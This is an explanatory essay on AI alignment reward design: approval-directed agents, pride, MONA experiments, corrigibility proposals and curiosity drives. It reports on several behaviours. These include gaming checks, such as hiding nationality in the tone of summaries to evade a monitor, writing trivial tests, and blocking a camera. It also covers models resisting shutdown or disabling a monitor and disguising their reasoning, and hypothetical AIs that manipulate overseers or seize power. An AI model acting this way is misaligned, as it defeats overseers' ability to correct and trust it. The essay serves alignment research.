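Pride in one's own character seems to grow out of other people's approval, so a designer who wants an AI to have such pride must decide what kind of approval the AI should care about. In the 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

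### Approving of the act

Arthur chooses the action Hugh would rate highest if he understood it, which can differ from the action that would leave Hugh most pleased. Suppose Arthur has made a serious mistake and can either report it or hide it so well that Hugh never finds out. Hugh would rate reporting it 0.8 out of 1 and hiding it 0, so Arthur reports it. An AI that cares how Hugh will feel afterwards would hide the mistake, because Hugh's contentment would be, say, 0.9 out of 1 if he never found out and 0.4 if he heard the bad news.

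Arthur, the AI, estimates how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought, even if the decision takes a millisecond, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. Errors should also do less damage. If Hugh would rate actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal pursues that goal and has a reason to hide the problem. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so at chess it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good.

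The scale Hugh uses to rate actions also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for waiting, so it drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for needless caution, Arthur still expects 0.99 for driving but slightly more than 0.995 for waiting, so it waits.

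In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes builds on a comparison by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes the output of its scoring code has a reason to edit the code, but an agent that judges plans by its present code doesn't, because that code gives the edit a low score. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, a person's verdict replaces the code, and an agent that maximizes the verdict has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person. Christiano's agent avoids this because Hugh, as he is now, would give a low rating to a plan to brainwash him.

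Byrnes notes that people consider several plans a second, so no supervisor could rate all of an AGI's plans, and a learned imitation of Hugh would have to do it. The imitation might differ from the real Hugh. It would also know no more than he does, so it couldn't judge a plan that used physics he had never heard of. Christiano hoped to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together, but Byrnes doubts that the algorithms proposed for this would work very well. Byrnes still wants to keep the idea of approving acts because he thinks people already do something like it.

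### How approval becomes pride

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes describes Approval Reward as strongest when a person and their friend Zoe are paying attention to each other. The person feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The reward also generalizes to when Zoe is absent, much as fear of a visible spider extends to one that is out of sight. Imagining what Zoe would think produces a fainter version of the reward.

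People imagine things constantly because it is quick and easy. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes guesses that some people imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day, and get a small reward when they like what they see, which he says is sometimes called pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a bit proud when wearing them, and again when mocking a stranger in skinny jeans.

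Pride can support long plans because it is rewarding immediately. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never been a doctor, so they can't have learned from the rewards of being one. But they can feel proud of the plan today. Byrnes thinks people who save up for a car usually do it the same way, by enjoying their own prudence or telling friends about it.

Approval Reward also gives people opinions about their own desires. In most reward-trained systems, wanting something is useful only because it helps the system get that thing. A person can want candy and wish they didn't, because their reward function responds to their thoughts as well as their actions. Byrnes says people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends if the friends could read their minds. This makes people fairly willing to let their values change. He warns that an AGI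 with the same drive might change its values a great deal after reflecting on them.

Byrnes expects that if a supervisor secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would be willing to deceive them. A supervisor therefore couldn't produce pride this way.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sketches what programmers would have to do to base an AGI's rewards on human approval. The system would watch many videos of people, and the programmers would find and label its concepts of human emotions. They would then make sure those concepts were active when the system dealt with people, and reward it when someone seemed to feel good about it. Videos could teach it sympathy, but nobody in a video is thinking about the system, so it would also need live conversation,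 in which a person might ask it to solve a problem and say "great!" when it did. With an ordinary video classifier, the programmers could choose whose approval counted, whereas parents can't choose whose approval their teenagers care about. Byrnes has no detailed model of human emotions to guide the labelling and doesn't know how to get one soon.

### Pleasing someone who doesn't exist

Byrnes illustrates approval of acts with the example of Alex, who is proud of his honesty because he admires Hugh, who values it. Alex would love to hear Hugh praise him, and he could earn the praise by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines now is appalled by the plan, so Alex dislikes it too. He might still go ahead if some other motive outweighed his pride.

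The admired person doesn't have to be alive or real. Byrnes points out that people can be guided by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Someone who wants a living person's good opinion could try to get it by behaving well or by manipulating that person. A cartoon character has no mind to manipulate, but wanting to look good to it can still affect behavior. Byrnes concludes that a desire for approval can be about how one is acting now, so it doesn't have to lead a system to seize power to secure that approval. In the July notes, where he argues with himself as an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that the hero can compliment them. The optimist replies that this is very uncommon.

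One reader of the March essay asked what would happen if the imagined approval drifted away from what is good, since a fictional character can't correct anyone. The reader also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for fictional approval. Byrnes didn't address the drift, but he answered the second point by saying he doesn't need the motive to be common. He argued that if a few people sometimes act on their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it, then brains can do this and he can study how.

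Another reader suggested that Alex might be honest only because Hugh would turn against him if he caught Alex lying. The reader also wondered whether copies of an AI might come to seek one another's approval instead of people's. Byrnes says that the essay contains no plan for safe AGI and that he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to one.

### Two routes to a chosen virtue

A designer who gives a system Approval Reward still has to influence what it becomes proud of. Byrnes describes two routes, which he sees as ends of a spectrum, and illustrates them with how a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur.

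In the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He learns about it, sees that they are impressed, and later feels proud just imagining their reaction. In the desire-first route, Bob loves drinking wine, and that love becomes part of his self-image.

Byrnes thinks the person-first route would probably produce a flatterer. Suppose the system admires Hugh, and Hugh has approved of it 100 times. It was honest 80 of those times but came across well to Hugh all 100 times. Credit assignment favours whatever best predicts the reward, so most of the value goes to coming across well. Byrnes adds that a system will probably learn how to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because its world-model is always trying to predict what the other person will do next, and that depends on how the system seems to them. A designer could try to stop the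 learning while the system's motives were still good, but Byrnes doubts that the good motives would come first.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route and would start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These aren't enough, because any system with goals benefits from understanding its situation, including one that means to deceive everybody. The system also has to become proud of being someone who understands things and explains them truthfully. Byrnes thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty, and he hopes to produce the truth-seeking adviser the same way.

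He suggests two ways that enjoyment could become pride, one of which is through admiration. If Bob finds wine exciting, he also gets excited when he sees someone else enthuse about it, and that excitement turns into admiration for the person. Bob then wants to be someone his new hero would admire. Similarly, a system that loved clear explanations might come to admire people who give them.

Byrnes is uncertain about the other way. He now leans towards explaining people's pride in sharing their interests by "cross-talk", in which a person's own enjoyment spills over into their thoughts about how another person feels, without any false belief. He used to think that people feel this pride because they wrongly assume that others have the same interests. A clever AGI would soon correct that mistake, so the effect is more likely to survive as a system gets smarter if it comes from cross-talk. He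 considers the question important but hasn't settled it.

His evidence for the desire-first route is mostly his own temperament. His pessimist calls the plan a Rube Goldberg machine (an absurdly complicated device for a simple job) and doubts that it would stay stable through new technology and self-modification. His optimist replies that nobody would have thought of the plan without the human example, so a simpler principle may lie behind it that would suggest better plans.

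### MONA: approval without long-range reward

Nobody has built a system along either route. The closest experiments test Christiano's simpler idea, that an AI should learn from approval of each act and not from how things turn out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, described a method they developed at Google DeepMind, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gains value from all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA it gains value only from

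reward now + approval now

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. This amounts to setting γ to 0 in the learning loop. A robot would learn to fetch the vacuum cleaner only if its overseer approved of fetching it, however clean the floor became afterwards.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

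**Loan applications.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's finances indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. Right decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best possible score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model beat this by describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones and then basing its decision on the tone. Its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. Switching only the nationalities sharply reduced its performance. The same switch had no effect on the MONA model, which scored about 0.4.

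In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the monitor may have had little to do with the concealment.

In a programming task, the same kind of model wrote ten tests for a problem, then code to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did much worse on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers because the models would otherwise have had little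 left to learn.

In a small grid world, a program received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The program was meant to push in one box, but it could block the camera with a second box and then push in both. Ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this because blocking the camera led to a second reward. MONA trained the program only on each move's immediate reward and approval, and the approval came from a policy that pushed in only one box, so the program did not learn to block the camera. Less accurate approval made the program worse at the task. Letting it learn from rewards further ahead helped, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

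The approval also has to be independent of real results. In another version of the loan experiment, a separate frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the score for that decision served as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders explored ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the researchers couldn't use that game to test whether MONA helps.

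Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably not learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects the results an expert would go on to get, the system earns at least as much reward as the expert, so it isn't limited to imitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning would typically still earn more, and they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. The loss of performance is also Byrnes's main reason for rejecting step-by-step approval.

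Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested imperfect approval by replacing MONA's perfect approval with a classifier trained on examples. In DeepMind's published results for the camera game, the program cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with the classifier also showed no cheating, but the program behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and attributes the low rate to too little training. A program that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either, so the result is weak evidence about whether imperfect approval is safe.

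### Flattery now, manipulation later

MONA removes the incentive to set up a trick that brings reward several steps later. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent flattery, because a flattering answer gets approval in one step. They suggest combining it with other methods, such as giving overseers better tools for judging each step.

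Another possible solution is to let overseers see what an answer leads to before they rate it. Liang and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025, using simulated consequences. But in the loan experiment, cheating returned when approval depended on results. Designers who wait for results to avoid the flattery that immediate approval encourages therefore give the system a reason to manipulate those results.

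Byrnes's notes describe an extreme form of the second danger: a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than any human can now. He would still combine the desire for real people's approval with the love of understanding, though he doesn't know in what proportions. The adviser has to share its insights with somebody, and he thinks that wanting real people's approval also brings good things, such as respect for democratic fairness.

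### Does approval restrain only those who might be caught?

Byrnes says in the July notes that he went back and forth on this question for a long time. The pessimistic argument he considers starts from a theory, popular in his professional circles, that people mostly act to raise their future status and often deceive themselves about it. Byrnes thinks the theory contains a good deal of truth but explains less than its supporters claim. If the theory is right, approval works among people of similar power because each can catch and shame the others. A person tempted to lie pictures being caught because it could happen, but a superintelligence with a good enough plan would find being caught inconceivable, and nothing would hold it back.

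The optimist uses the cartoon character to argue that people also care about how they are acting now, whether or not anyone finds out. The pessimist allows that pride may work for a while but thinks it needs occasional contact with people who might really disapprove, because people start to think and act badly in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Neither one politician nor a general impression about power is much evidence.

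The optimist also suggests that the need for contact might depend on a setting in the brain that programmers could change. The pessimist doubts this, because a detector that stops learning from real reactions may lose its meaning as the system's ideas change. They leave this unresolved.

The optimist's last example is Byrnes's own honesty, which seems to rest on pride in being honest and correct. Fear of being caught would be a poor substitute, because a ruthless AGI that was very afraid of being caught would wait until it had an excellent plan.

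In a thought experiment in *Reward Function Design*, an all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a button that he can press without anyone ever finding out. If he presses it, an alien he will never meet gets a speck of dust in its eye, and 100,000 people never catch HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse every day, until Omega proposes to destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. He refuses, although he has got away with every earlier press. An AGI that had got away with breaking small rules would learn from behaviour-only rewards that breaking rules brings reward. In his notes, Byrnes attributes the difference to his own reward function, which responds to whether he believes the aliens are happy.

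The refusal is imagined, and it may come more from sympathy than from pride. But it shows how a reward could restrain someone who was certain to escape punishment, as long as the reward function could still detect what they believed they were doing. Byrnes thinks a setup like the desire-first route could make a virtue this robust.

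## Drives meant to keep the system correctable

Any of the drives described so far could turn out differently than its designer hopes, so designers want a system that people can still switch off or retrain when they find a mistake. AI safety researchers call this property corrigibility and use the word in two main senses.

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures such as an off switch, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. In 2017 Christiano used the word more broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain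 in effective control of their resources. An AI that obeyed every order to shut down but let its owner lose track of its work would not be corrigible in Christiano's sense.

Byrnes doubts that a corrigible assistant would do much about the danger from other people's AIs. But a designer might want a system to be somewhat corrigible whatever its goal.

### Why a goal about the future leads to resistance

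Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the basic difficulty: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A system that pursues a future result has a reason to stay switched on until it achieves it. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because changing the goal is like replacing the system with one that pursues something else.

Rewarding the system for accepting shutdown can make it shut itself down. Suppose a system expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if someone switches it off. It will try to keep people away from the off switch. If the designer raises the value of being off to 12, the system will press the switch itself. It leaves the switch alone only when the two values are equal, but the value of running changes with every new opportunity. Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024.

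His theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the switch, not about the interference itself. Thorstad objects that an agent with some respect for people would care about the interference, at least once they had asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but when he says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. A request is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. This answer works for an agent that already gives weight to people's wishes, and a brain-like AGI would do so only if its reward function had trained it to.

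### One score for the goal and one for control

Thornley's assumption fails for any system that cares about how it gets a result. Byrnes illustrates such desires with a restaurant customer invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap it back. If the customer's desires are purely consequentialist, meaning they care only about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money. But Byrnes points out that they might enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, a non-consequentialist desire that the swaps satisfy cheaply.

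In a 2021 proposal, reprinted in *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives a system a desire of each kind. His example is an AI that wants paperclips. It scores each plan on how well it matches the concepts "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores and picks a plan that does well on both.

A ranking of final outcomes can't replace the control score. Suppose that in one history people run their own affairs throughout. In another, the AI locks them up for thirty years, gathers power, and then hands everything back, leaving the world in exactly the same final state. Any ranking of final outcomes must rate the two histories equally, even though people remain in control only in the first. A system that wanted people to end up in control might therefore choose the second.

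The result depends on how the system combines the scores. Here are three plans with made-up scores out of 10:

| Plan | Goal | Control | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people first | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Seize power | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Slowly talk people into handing over control | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

With equal weights on the goal and control, the system doesn't seize power, but it still ends up in charge because it chooses slow persuasion. With a weight of 0.3 on the goal and 0.7 on control, it asks first. Among these three plans, it asks first whenever the goal's weight is below 0.4.

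### The nearest unblocked strategy

A capable planner would consider far more than three plans. Suppose it finds a gentler form of persuasion that scores 9.5 for the goal and 8 for control. Even with the safer weights, this plan gets 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.45 and beats asking first. If the designer raised the weight on control again, the planner could search again. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. After a designer penalises a bad plan, the system often chooses a similar one that the penalty doesn't quite cover.

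A minimum control score has the same weakness, since the gentler persuasion would pass a minimum of 8 and then win on its goal score. The designer could instead give control absolute priority and use the goal score only to break ties. But a plan to do nothing might score highest for control, at 9.5, and the system would then never do any work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives absolute priority only to an instruction to shut down, so no amount of success at a task can make up for evading one. This would stop a system from ignoring the instruction, but the system might still slowly persuade people never to give it.

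Byrnes's better answer is that a system can think as far ahead about human control as it does about paperclips. The slow persuasion scored 7 because each conversation looked harmless. A system that thought the plan through would see that in ten years people would have given up control, and might score it 2. With equal weights, the plan's total would then be 5.5, well below the 7.5 for asking first. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people are wrong to picture a desire to keep humans in control as a rule the AI grudgingly follows while searching for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, uses all their intelligence and creativity to be one.

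A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that even an enthusiastic agent looks for ways to satisfy all its desires at once, some of which will look like loopholes to others. For example, people who hate picking up insects are happy to have someone else do it. Similarly, an AI that dislikes committing murder won't necessarily build a successor that dislikes it, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to want that too.

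Byrnes suggested that a desire for the world to *continuously* keep some property, such as people having power, would carry over to successors because it isn't about the AI's own conduct. The commenter agreed that this could add a lot of stability but said he would still call it a desire about consequences. Either way, a system with this desire would have a reason not to lock people up for thirty years, and the control score is meant to provide that reason.

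### Can the idea of control survive a better understanding of people?

A far-sighted control score helps only if the system can tell when people have lost control. Byrnes argued that it might not be able to in his May 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An ontology is a basic picture of what exists. The post extends his argument about manipulation and free will, described earlier, to empowerment, obedience and corrigibility.

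An AI could avoid shutdown by disabling the off switch or by talking people out of wanting to use it. Most people would say both conflict with corrigibility, the second because it undermines the supervisor's free will. That reason would mean little to an AI that could predict how each sentence would change the supervisor's mind. Byrnes compares such an AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, to whom letting the rocks decide for themselves would make no sense.

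In the example, the control score for slow persuasion would then depend on what the system called it. The plan might score 2 if called manipulation and 9 if called helpful advice, raising its total under equal weights from 5.5 to 9. People also choose the flattering description. Byrnes notes that a famous book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

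He looked for a better definition and found none he could use. One candidate compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have concluded on their own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. He considers this worth exploring but has no idea what reward would produce a desire for anything so abstract. Another defines an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. By that definition, someone an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips would still be an agent if they pursued paperclips cleverly.

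He also considers whether the flaw matters in practice. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still work at NASA planning routes to it. Similarly, a young AGI might develop human-like intuitions about free will and do a lot of useful work before those intuitions caused trouble. But a NASA engineer ignores the illusion when calculating a route, and an AGI might likewise ignore its idea of manipulation when planning and use its more accurate model of people instead.

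Making the AGI bad at influencing people, like a brilliant engineer with no social skills, would avoid the question for a while, but Byrnes expects that a competent superintelligence would eventually understand people. He guesses that none of these concepts has a precise definition that would help with alignment. If he is right, the two-score design is safest in a system that doesn't yet understand people well.

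### Deferring because people know better

Some designs try to make a system accept correction without relying on a concept of human control. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, a robot's goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot leaves its off switch working.

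This reason weakens as the robot learns. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good and thinks the owner judges wrongly 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and letting the owner decide is worth about 9.4, so it would rather disable the switch. A more basic limitation, which Hudson points out, is that the robot must already be trying to satisfy a human's wishes. Getting a brain-like AGI to do that would require solving most of the reward design problem first.

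### Rewarding actions as if the system could refuse

Hudson proposes a way to alter almost any goal so that a system pursues it without resisting updates. In the main example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables the tile. Suppose the choices have these values under the original goal:

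| Choice | Original value | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight there and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

Under its original reward, the agent would refuse to shut down, and if the designer banned refusals, it would take the detour to the button. The corrigibility transformation gives the agent a way to refuse without penalty, then rewards each action with the value it would have had *if the agent had refused*, plus a small bonus (here 0.1) for accepting. Pressing the button now only wastes time, so the agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request. The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and γ is 0, so later rewards don't count. This resembles MONA, except that the long-range estimate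 comes from the AI's own predictions instead of an overseer.

Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the altered goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. In a grid-world experiment like the example, the agent with the altered goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In another experiment, where agents picked fruit, a large bonus for accepting updates worked about as well as the altered goal.

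Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the altered goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests that were impossible without cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time without the altered goal and 1% of the time with it. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 90% of the time, because their goal was still to pass the tests. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when it is in their instructions, but not that training would give them the goal.

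In a brain-like system, the value function would estimate what each action is worth, and it is least reliable for new plans. The transformation also removes only the motive to avoid updates. A system that wanted paperclips could still gain by persuading people to give up their steel, and Hudson warns that a corrigible system might do serious damage before anyone requested an update. Passing corrigibility on to successors also requires a penalty for every action that creates an incorrigible agent, and Hudson's proof assumes that the designer knows which actions those are.

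### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers three coins to two if it runs for an hour either way, but has no preference between an hour with two coins and a day with three.

An agent can lack a preference between shutting down after an hour and after a day without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, adding one more coin to the day-long option would make it prefer that option and give it a reason to resist an early shutdown. An agent that lacks a preference would still have none after the coin was added.

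Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents this way on grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that this loses value. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run offers 100, an ordinary agent delays shutdown and gets 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture the loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge the problem. A designer might accept the loss because it arises when the system could prolong its own operation, a decision people could make for it.

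Hudson instead worries that an agent that plans separately for each possible history length also plans for the case in which it survives a shutdown command. When comparing long histories, the agent treats its survival as certain, however unlikely that is.

### Paying a system not to rebel

MacAskill and Thornley's proposal, risk aversion, accepts that the system may want something bad and tries to make cooperation more attractive than a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that the value of wealth *w*, in dollars, is roughly

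u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. It is then worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay *x* dollars, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which holds for a payment of $394 or more. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. By contrast, an AI that valued resources in simple proportion would want more than half the universe. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI would then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394.

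Forethought concedes that this won't hold back an AI that is nearly certain of winning, but expects weaker AIs to come first and to help align the stronger ones. As described earlier, Byrnes objected that honest advice is a better option for the AI than rebellion only if people are more likely to accept the advice than the rebellion is to succeed. He added that paying for accepted advice makes things worse, because an AI that badly wants a small sum will tell people whatever they are likely to accept.

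Thornley answered that developers should pay the AI for good conduct whether or not they take its advice, and add a bonus later if the advice proves good. By the formula above, $500 is worth 0.993, so an honest adviser would have almost everything it wanted and could only gain from the bonus. This answers the objection for an AI that values having $500 and then being destroyed almost as much as ruling the universe. Nobody has shown how to produce such a desire in a brain-like AGI, and if the training went slightly wrong, the AI might want something it could not buy with its pay.

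### Is corrigibility unnatural for a capable agent?

Yudkowsky regards corrigibility as unnatural for a capable agent. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes first attributed this view to an expectation that superintelligent AIs will be purely consequentialist. After a commenter said that this misread Yudkowsky, Byrnes added a note asking why *anyone* might expect pure consequentialism. He answers three possible arguments for expecting it.

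One objection to such drives is that purely consequentialist AIs will outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that the first superintelligence may be able to prevent any rival from appearing, and doesn't need to be purely consequentialist to do so. The mathematician John von Neumann had ordinary human scruples, but a million sped-up copies of him could probably do this.

Another argument is that a system's consequentialist desires will override its other desires as it reflects on what it wants. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, because a system uses its intelligence only to pursue things it wants. But he isn't sure, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he lists it among the three failures he has spent the most time on.

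The third argument is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, which in the limit is a ruthless pursuit of reward. Byrnes takes this argument seriously for rewards based only on behaviour, and hopes that rewards based on thoughts can avoid the problem.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a statistical argument in 2023 for why a trained system might avoid shutdown. Suppose a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to other states. Take any function that favours shutdown, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the system could keep returning to. The resulting function favours staying on, provided the system gives enough weight to future rewards. If there are nine such states, the chance that the system prefers shutdown is at most about one in ten.

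Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one, and current AI systems also carry concepts from one case to another. A brain-like system would too, since its value function attaches value to concepts. But it might carry over the wrong concept, as the agents that ran past the coin did.

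A commenter on Byrnes's May post argued that corrigibility may be natural after all. A general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on the others, the mind could not do anything complicated. On this view, a capable mind must contain something like corrigibility between its parts.

Byrnes answered that if he wants to wear a wet sweater in ten minutes, he still won't shrink it in a very hot dryer, because the wish to look nice stays at the back of his mind while he thinks about drying. An AI could keep its supervisor's wishes at the back of its mind in the same way. He calls this a research direction and has no plan for producing it. The commenter replied that people often get lost in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

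Experiments give some evidence of how readily current language models accept shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply.

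Thorstad considers the study weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because it tested only one task, nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the problem. The study is also weak evidence about brain-like AGI. Language models have learned from human text how a reasonable person responds to a clear request, but a brain-like system could understand the request perfectly and still not want to comply.

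## Curiosity drives and how to limit them

Designers might add the drives described so far to make a system safe or useful. They are likely to add a curiosity drive, a reward for finding or learning something new, because the system may never learn much without one.

In the learning loop, the value function changes only when it has made a wrong prediction. Suppose a system starts in a maze with every weight at 0, and only the exit gives a reward. Until the system stumbles on the exit, every step produces

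error = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

and teaches the value function nothing. Researchers call such rewards sparse. A designer could add a small reward for each step in the right direction, but someone has to work out those steps, and an agent may settle down at one of them, as in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues. A curiosity drive gives a beginner something to learn from almost anywhere.

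### Error and progress

The world-model already learns from its wrong predictions. A curiosity drive also rewards the system for going where its predictions are wrong. (Rewarding it for being right would fail, because it could sit in a dark room and predict darkness.) The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two formulas in 1991, which *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares:

error reward = prediction error

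progress reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a television shows random static. Nobody can predict static, so the system's prediction error stays at 1.0. A puzzle also starts with an error of 1.0, but the system gets better at it, and the error falls to 0.6, then 0.36, and so on.

| Visit | Television: error reward | Television: progress reward | Puzzle: error reward | Puzzle: progress reward |
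|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With the error reward, the television gives more reward than the puzzle from the second visit onwards, so the system ends up watching static, which is called the noisy-TV problem. With the progress reward, the television gives no reward, and the puzzle gives reward only until the system has mastered it. The puzzle's total reward cannot exceed 1.0, its initial error.

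Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that they knew of no practical way to measure it. They kept the reward for prediction error and changed what the agent had to predict.

### Experiments in games

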